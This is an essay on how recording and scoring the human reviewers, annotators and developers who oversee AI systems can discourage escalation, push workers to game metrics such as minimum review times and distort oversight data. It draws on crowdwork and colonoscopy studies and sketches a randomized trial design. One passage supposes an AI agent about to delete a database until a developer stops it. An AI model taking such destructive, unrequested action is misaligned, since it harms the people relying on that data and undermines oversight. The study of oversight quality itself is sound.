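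Workers consider monitoring fairer when the company is open about it, but that openness can also reveal which decisions the company prefers. A company can largely avoid this by telling reviewers what it records, who will see it and that it may ask them about any decision, without telling them which decision it would have preferred. This gets harder as reviewers learn their auditors' preferences, though rotating the auditors would help.

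The method also takes time. If an explanation takes five minutes and a reviewer handles 100 approvals a day, explaining all of them would take more than eight hours. Explaining two chosen at random would take ten minutes, and since the reviewer can't tell in advance which two, they have a reason to make every approval with some care. But the chance of having to explain any one decision is only 2%, so a tired reviewer may risk a careless approval. Sampling dangerous changes more often would raise that chance where it matters.

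### Escalating, disagreeing and stopping an agent

A chilling effect would do the most harm to the rarest and most valuable things supervisors do: asking a colleague for a second opinion, giving a label that others will disagree with, and stopping an agent mid-task. All three take time, stand out in a log, and often turn out to have been unnecessary.

Recording can discourage reviewers from escalating, which means passing a doubtful case to someone more senior. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 changes, each with a 5% chance of causing $100,000 of damage. Escalating all of them is well worth it for the company, because it costs $1,000 of a colleague's time, at $50 per change, and on average prevents one $100,000 loss. But on average 19 of the 20 escalations will be false alarms. A manager who looks only at the log will see a slow reviewer who is wrong 95% of the time, and a reviewer who expects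 this will escalate less.

A company can avoid this by judging reviewers on whether their doubts were reasonable given what they knew. It could also leave escalations out of its speed statistics at no cost.

Annotators face a similar problem when a platform measures accuracy by agreement with other annotators. Suppose a careful reader notices something in 50 of 1,000 items that most people miss, such as sarcasm. If she labels those items honestly, she will agree with the majority on at most 95% of all items, whereas she could reach 100% by guessing what the others will say. A platform that drops anyone below 97% will therefore drop her for labeling honestly. This can happen even if she doesn't feel watched, but she will learn to label as the majority does more quickly if her score is always on the screen.

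Stopping an agent is hard to defend afterwards because a successful stop prevents the damage that would have justified it. If a developer interrupts an agent that was about to delete a database, the log shows only an unfinished task and an intact database. If the developer lets it continue and the database is deleted, part of the blame falls on the agent. Dashboards that rank developers by lines of accepted code make stopping even harder to defend, because interrupted work adds no lines.

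Research on other jobs gives some support to these worries. Sum and colleagues cite a study of London bus drivers who changed how they drove to avoid alerts from a monitoring system or to beat their earlier scores. They also describe teachers who used software to monitor their pupils and were themselves monitored by supervisors and parents. The teachers chose which data to highlight and which to leave out, because their monitoring of pupils had become a measure of their own performance. People who are observed while they oversee AI are in much the same position. People may also stop volunteering information after disputes over how fairly an employer uses it, as happened with the airlines' self-reporting schemes.

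Not all the evidence suggests that reviewers stay silent. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a study of child welfare screeners, who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A fault in the system made some scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow the system's recommendation in those cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about each family and a strong reason to care about the result, unlike an annotator who sees one sentence at a time and earns a few cents for each.

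Fear of blame can also make people too cautious. If reviewers get into trouble only for approving a bad change, they can protect themselves by refusing or escalating everything. The senior colleague who receives all these escalations then has no time to read them, so changes are again approved in two seconds, now by someone who is paid more.

### From call centres to AI reviewers

Evidence from annotators and moderators themselves is mostly descriptive. The Appen workers who were afraid to leave their computers, and the American data workers whose time limits were too short, may well have done worse work as a result. But neither survey compared the accuracy of recorded workers with that of similar unrecorded workers, so the surveys can't show how much of the problem comes from monitoring and how much from targets and insecure contracts.

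The experiments that make such comparisons took place in factories, simulators and online studies. They are easiest to apply to AI review when the task is similar, as in Skitka and colleagues' simulated cockpit, where people had to notice when a machine was wrong. Bernstein's factory is harder to apply, and studies that counted calls or keystrokes are harder still. Even an experiment with a similar task may leave out the reviewer's risk of losing a contract, which matters most for a chilling effect.

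A company with enough reviewers could test how recording affects their reviews by dividing them at random into three groups. One group's logs would go to their managers, another's would go only to an audit team, and the third would have only their decisions logged. The company would then give every reviewer the same planted errors, along with some ambiguous cases that a good reviewer should escalate.

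Suppose reviewers in one group catch 60% of the planted errors and those in another catch 70%. The company would need about 350 planted errors in each group, or seven reviewers with 50 errors each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It should use more reviewers, because individuals differ in skill and one very good person could distort the result. It should also count the ambiguous cases separately, since a group might catch more of the obvious errors and escalate fewer of the doubtful ones.

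The test would also have to run for months. Cornelius König told Scientific American that workers may improve briefly when monitoring starts and then return to their usual habits, and he points to growing evidence that even police body cameras don't significantly change behaviour in the long term. A company that measured only the first few weeks might pay for a permanent recording system because of an improvement that had already worn off.

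## Whether the records still measure oversight

Recording can change what a log means as well as how people review. Suppose a company finds that reviewers who wait longer before approving a change catch more errors, because careful reading takes time. If the company then tells everyone to wait longer, reviewers can obey without reading any more carefully, and a long wait no longer shows that anybody read the change. A measure tends to become unreliable once people are judged by it, which economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

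Records are most likely to stop measuring oversight when reviewers can change the recorded number much more easily than they can do the work. For example, a reviewer can log a 45-second wait without reading anything, but has to examine the material to find a planted error.

### A rule against quick approvals

Suppose half of a company's reviewers take 60 seconds over each change and catch 90% of the harmful ones, while the other half take 10 seconds and catch 40%. The company starts flagging anyone who takes less than 45 seconds. The faster reviewers now leave each change open for 45 seconds, then approve it as before. The careful reviewers learn that 45 seconds is enough to avoid a flag, so they hurry.

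| | Time before | Caught before | Time after | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful reviewers** | 60 seconds | 90% | 45 seconds | 80% |
| **Skimmers** | 10 seconds | 40% | 45 seconds | 40% |
| **Average** | 35 seconds | 65% | 45 seconds | 60% |

A manager would see the average review get 10 seconds longer and the share of flagged reviewers fall from half to zero, although the team now misses more harmful changes. The company also can no longer pick out the skimmers by their review times, as it could before the rule, because everyone now takes 45 seconds.

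This outcome depends on how people respond. If the careful reviewers had kept taking 60 seconds, the share caught would have stayed at 65%, and the company would have paid for the skimmers' extra time without gaining anything. If some skimmers used the extra time to read, and so caught 80%, the rule could help, but a quarter of them would have to do this just to make up for the careful reviewers' hurrying. The company can't tell from the waiting times whether the skimmers are reading.

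### Seven minutes for a colonoscopy

Doctors have tried a rule of this kind. During a colonoscopy, they look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, while slowly withdrawing the instrument. Those who take longer tend to find more. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a review, cites an analysis in which each extra minute was associated with a 3.6% increase in the detection rate for adenomas, a common type of polyp. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, an examination that found an adenoma had taken longer than one that didn't about 70% of the time.

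One American medical centre asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. According to *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008), which covers 23,910 examinations, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per examination, initially 0.48, did not rise significantly. This suggests that longer withdrawal times are mostly a sign of a thorough examination rather than a cause of better detection. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, had raised both possibilities.

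Detection did not fall either, so the rule did no visible harm of the kind in the worked example. The study also had no comparison hospital, and two-thirds of examinations already met the target. Hsieh, Tseng and Chou (2009) reported a better result with a single endoscopist in *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. One doctor trying to improve may use the extra minutes differently from 42 doctors following a policy.

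### What clicks reveal about labels

Researchers have long known that workers' behaviour can help predict the quality of their annotation. In 2011 Rzeszotarski and Kittur, in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, logged the clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, keystrokes and pauses of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. A model predicted whether a submission was at least 80% accurate, using only scrolling, mouse movement and a discrepancy between two records of the time taken. It was right 78% of the time, whereas always guessing "yes" would have been right 63% of the time.

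In another task, workers tagged images, and a model using the time taken and the number of different characters typed separated cheats from the rest with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for assuming that nobody cheated. Exact scores were harder to predict. In a reading test, behaviour accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the number of correct answers.

Adding workers' identities to the noun model helped much more, raising the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.33 to 0.89. Only 21 people had produced the 185 submissions, so the model could learn which workers were usually accurate. A company that already has a reviewer's past results may therefore gain little from recording how they scroll.

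The workers in these experiments uploaded their logs voluntarily and had no target for scrolling or time. Rzeszotarski and Kittur foresaw some faking, and merged repeated scrolling into a single event so that nobody could look busy just by scrolling up and down. They also asked some workers to cheat cleverly at the image task, but the aim was to fool an inattentive employer, not to produce a convincing log. The experiments don't show whether the predictions would stay accurate once workers knew which behavior the model used.

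Later studies found more specific patterns. *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018) applied the approach to people judging search results, and used the predictions to combine their labels and decide how many to collect. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) identified a group of forecasters who looked at the crowd's average forecast and then often submitted exactly that number. This is a better use of telemetry than timing people, because the log gives some idea of where an answer came from. But a forecaster who knew about the check could get around it by opening a few other pages and changing the number slightly.

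de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked reading more closely. They blurred the text on the screen so that 300 people had to move the mouse over it to read two chatbot answers and choose the better one. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Annotators who reread an answer tended to agree more with the others, while those who took longer tended to agree less, probably because close choices take more time. In the 2011 image task, by contrast, more time predicted better work. A company that learned from one task that slow work is good work could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

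Low coverage is just as ambiguous. De Langis and colleagues point out that someone who reads few of the words may be careless, or may have seen at once that one answer was clearly worse. They discarded cases in which people read less than 10% of the words, so the reviewer who scrolled through a tenth of a code change would be right at that limit.

Clearer instructions can also improve quick work without slowing it down. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people labelled 100 images in an average of 4.68 minutes, or less than three seconds each. Clear rules raised accuracy to 85.6%, and people who had them did better however long they took. A company worried about two-second labels might improve them more by rewriting the instructions than by setting a minimum time.

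### Scores that reward the expected answer

Many companies judge annotators by their answers, which are harder to fake than waiting times. They compare each answer with a senior checker's, other annotators', or the known answer to a test question. But a careful reader can score badly for correctly labeling sarcasm that most people miss.

*Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes two annotation centres in India, where a researcher spent 160 hours watching people work. Managers tracked hourly output, handling times and errors, and combined them into a performance score from 1 to 4. If a checker changed a label, the original counted as the annotator's error. When an annotator and her colleagues couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, one colleague told her to skip it, because managers would call a meeting and lecture them if their accuracy dropped.

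Skipping the item protected her score, but it also hid from the client that several people had found it ambiguous. An annotator who is nearly always right about clear items and often wrong about ambiguous ones can raise their accuracy by skipping those. The client then gets a cleaner dataset with fewer of the cases a model most needs help with.

The scores also left out cooperation. When an adult and three children went round a shop with automated checkout, several annotators each followed one child on video. They then worked out the bill together, but the system could credit the result to only one annotator.

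High accuracy figures can hide these problems. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) reports that Indian annotation companies typically put data through three rounds of checks and reached about 98% accuracy before delivery. That is good evidence that the labels matched what the checkers wanted, but weaker evidence that they were right where the correct answer was disputed. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), based on nine months of fieldwork in China, concludes that accuracy is partly a performance for clients, and that reconciling ambiguous cases with the demand for precision takes a lot of hidden work.

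Paying people to agree with one another can make their reports less truthful. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran a game in which each player privately saw one of two sweets and reported which it was. Players' pay depended on how their reports compared with other players' reports. Under one payment rule, players could earn $1.20 or $1.50 a round if they all named the same sweet every time, compared with an average of $0.91 if everybody told the truth. When coordinating paid better than honesty, most players coordinated, and their reports revealed nothing about the sweets they had seen. Other rules made coordinating less profitable, but players still didn't become truthful. Most players were truthful throughout when they weren't paid by comparison.

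The game made coordination unusually easy. Players could see a summary of earlier reports and had been told in the instructions that false ones were acceptable. Annotators who never see each other's labels would find it harder to coordinate. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) tested a more careful bonus scheme in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. Workers made more of an effort under it and didn't seem to coordinate on empty answers. An experiment by Horton, Chen and Shaw, summarised in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), found that penalising disagreement raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5, from 2.08.

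These findings are compatible because agreement is a good guide when most careful people can find the right answer, but a poor one when only one person has noticed something. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, proved that rewarding agreement can draw out what everyone knows in common, but that if nobody can check the answers, no payment scheme can reliably draw out private knowledge without assumptions about who knows what. A reviewer who alone spots a subtle fault has this kind of private knowledge.

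Test questions avoid the problem only if their writers got the answers right, but they can still be useful for teaching. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked people to draw boxes around faces in photographs. Paying them by the face, offering bonuses and splitting up the task all failed to improve the work, but openly marked test questions with immediate feedback did improve it. The best version, which added warnings and bonuses, raised accuracy by about 7% over the baseline.

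Attaching consequences to a measure doesn't always ruin it. Here, the easiest way to get a good score was to draw the boxes properly. But the researchers also cite evidence that feedback can bias people towards the examples used to train them. This bias matters little when people mark the edges of a face, but much more when they judge whether a joke is offensive.

### Who is left in the data

Opt-outs and resignations change whose judgement a company records. In a statement quoted in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), Meta said it needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Once employees could pause the tool, the examples would leave out whatever they preferred to do unobserved. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exclusion, so which requests it granted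 could also affect which kinds of work were missing.

Selection can push the figures in either direction. Suppose a team has 50 careful reviewers, who catch 90% of harmful changes, and 50 skimmers, who catch 40%, as before. If 25 careful reviewers opt out of recording, the company will calculate from the other 75 that its team catches 57%. If 25 skimmers opt out instead, it will calculate 73%. The true figure is 65% in both cases, because nobody has changed how they review.

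Resignations can change the oversight itself. If the 25 careful reviewers leave and the remaining staff take over their work, the team really will catch only 57%. Careful reviewers might leave because they especially dislike being timed or find it easier to get other jobs. Monitoring could also drive out people who were doing very little.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that individual crowdworkers' accuracy changed very little over long periods. If reviewers are similar, a change in a team's average accuracy may come more from people joining and leaving than from anyone improving. However, the study measured accuracy mainly by agreement with other workers, and it could track long-term accuracy only for workers who stayed.

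A company can check for selection bias by planting errors in the work everyone reviews, including people who have opted out of telemetry. It can score the results from their decisions alone. If the people who opted out catch more errors than the rest, the recordings understate the team's performance and leave out some of its best judgement.

### Measures that are harder to fake

A reviewer can't fake catching a deliberately planted error, but one who refuses every change will catch all the planted errors. The company must therefore also count how many good changes each reviewer refuses.

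Writing the errors takes the most work. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers start to recognise test questions if the pool is small. They also cite a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be about the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. The rule comes from tasks such as estimating prices, but it gives a rough idea of scale. A reviewer who handles 5,000 requests a year would get about 70 seeded errors. If each error takes an hour to write and can be used on ten reviewers before they start telling each other about it, a company with 100 reviewers would need about 700 hours a year to write them.

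Later outcomes, such as a crash caused by an approved change, are even harder to fake, and they reveal mistakes nobody thought to plant. But they are rare and may come months after the approval, when the reviewer has left. Several people may also have approved parts of the faulty code. And outcomes reveal only bad approvals, since a sound change that a reviewer wrongly refused never runs.

Outcomes can also support a simpler measure. The review of colonoscopy quality reports that a six-minute minimum inspection time is associated with fewer cancers appearing between screenings. This is only a correlation, and the doctors' carefulness may account for it, but it is a reason not to dismiss inspection time altogether.

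The easiest option is to use only aggregates, with no consequences for individuals. A reviewer has little reason to fake a 45-second wait if nobody will see it under their name. But the company then can't find the person who needs help or shouldn't be reviewing.

Aggregates are also safe only if nobody higher up is judged by them. At the Indian annotation centres, the daily reports to clients contained only team totals. To make the totals look good, team leaders tracked each annotator by the hour, and some told annotators they couldn't go to lunch until they had met the target. A software company that promised its client a certain average review time could easily create the same pressure.

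### A trial with three groups

A company could test both how recording affects its reviewers' work and whether the records remain informative by randomly dividing the reviewers into three groups. Managers would see each reviewer's waiting times and scrolling in the first group and only totals in the second. For the third group, the company would keep only the reviewers' decisions.

For both groups with recorded times, the company would calculate how well waiting time predicted catching a seeded error. In the group where managers saw only totals, software would do the calculation and then delete the names. If the link weakened over several months only in the group where managers could see individual times, that would be strong evidence that judging people by the measure had made it less reliable.

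Suppose the company wants to be able to detect a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of errors caught. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeded errors needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,100

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power, the bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. With 50 errors per reviewer, each group would need 22 reviewers.

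That is too few, because reviewers differ in skill. The company has to allow for this by multiplying the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between reviewers. If reviewers' true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 9 percentage points, ρ is about 0.05 and the multiplier is 3.45. Each group then needs about 3,800 error tests, or 76 reviewers. Fewer would be needed if the company tested everyone before the trial, since it could compare each person with their own earlier results.

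Even a large trial could miss small effects. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 errors per group, before allowing for repeated tests on the same people. A company that found no difference in the smaller trial could rule out a large effect, but not one of about two percentage points.

The group with the least recording must still know that its work counts. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), a randomised experiment on labelling cells in images, quality was 7.2% lower among workers who knew their labels would be thrown away unchecked. If reviewers thought the lack of telemetry meant that nobody cared about their decisions, comparing the groups would make recording look better than it is. The company should tell all three groups that it plants errors and uses the results.

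The same experiment measured quality only among people who chose to do the work, and its researchers acknowledged that this could bias the result. A trial of recording would have a similar problem if good reviewers were more likely to leave one group than another. Reviewers' results from before the trial would at least show how good those who left had been. Asking for volunteers would make the trial fairer to the people in it, but those who object most to being recorded would probably stay out, so the trial would provide the least evidence about the people recording might affect most.
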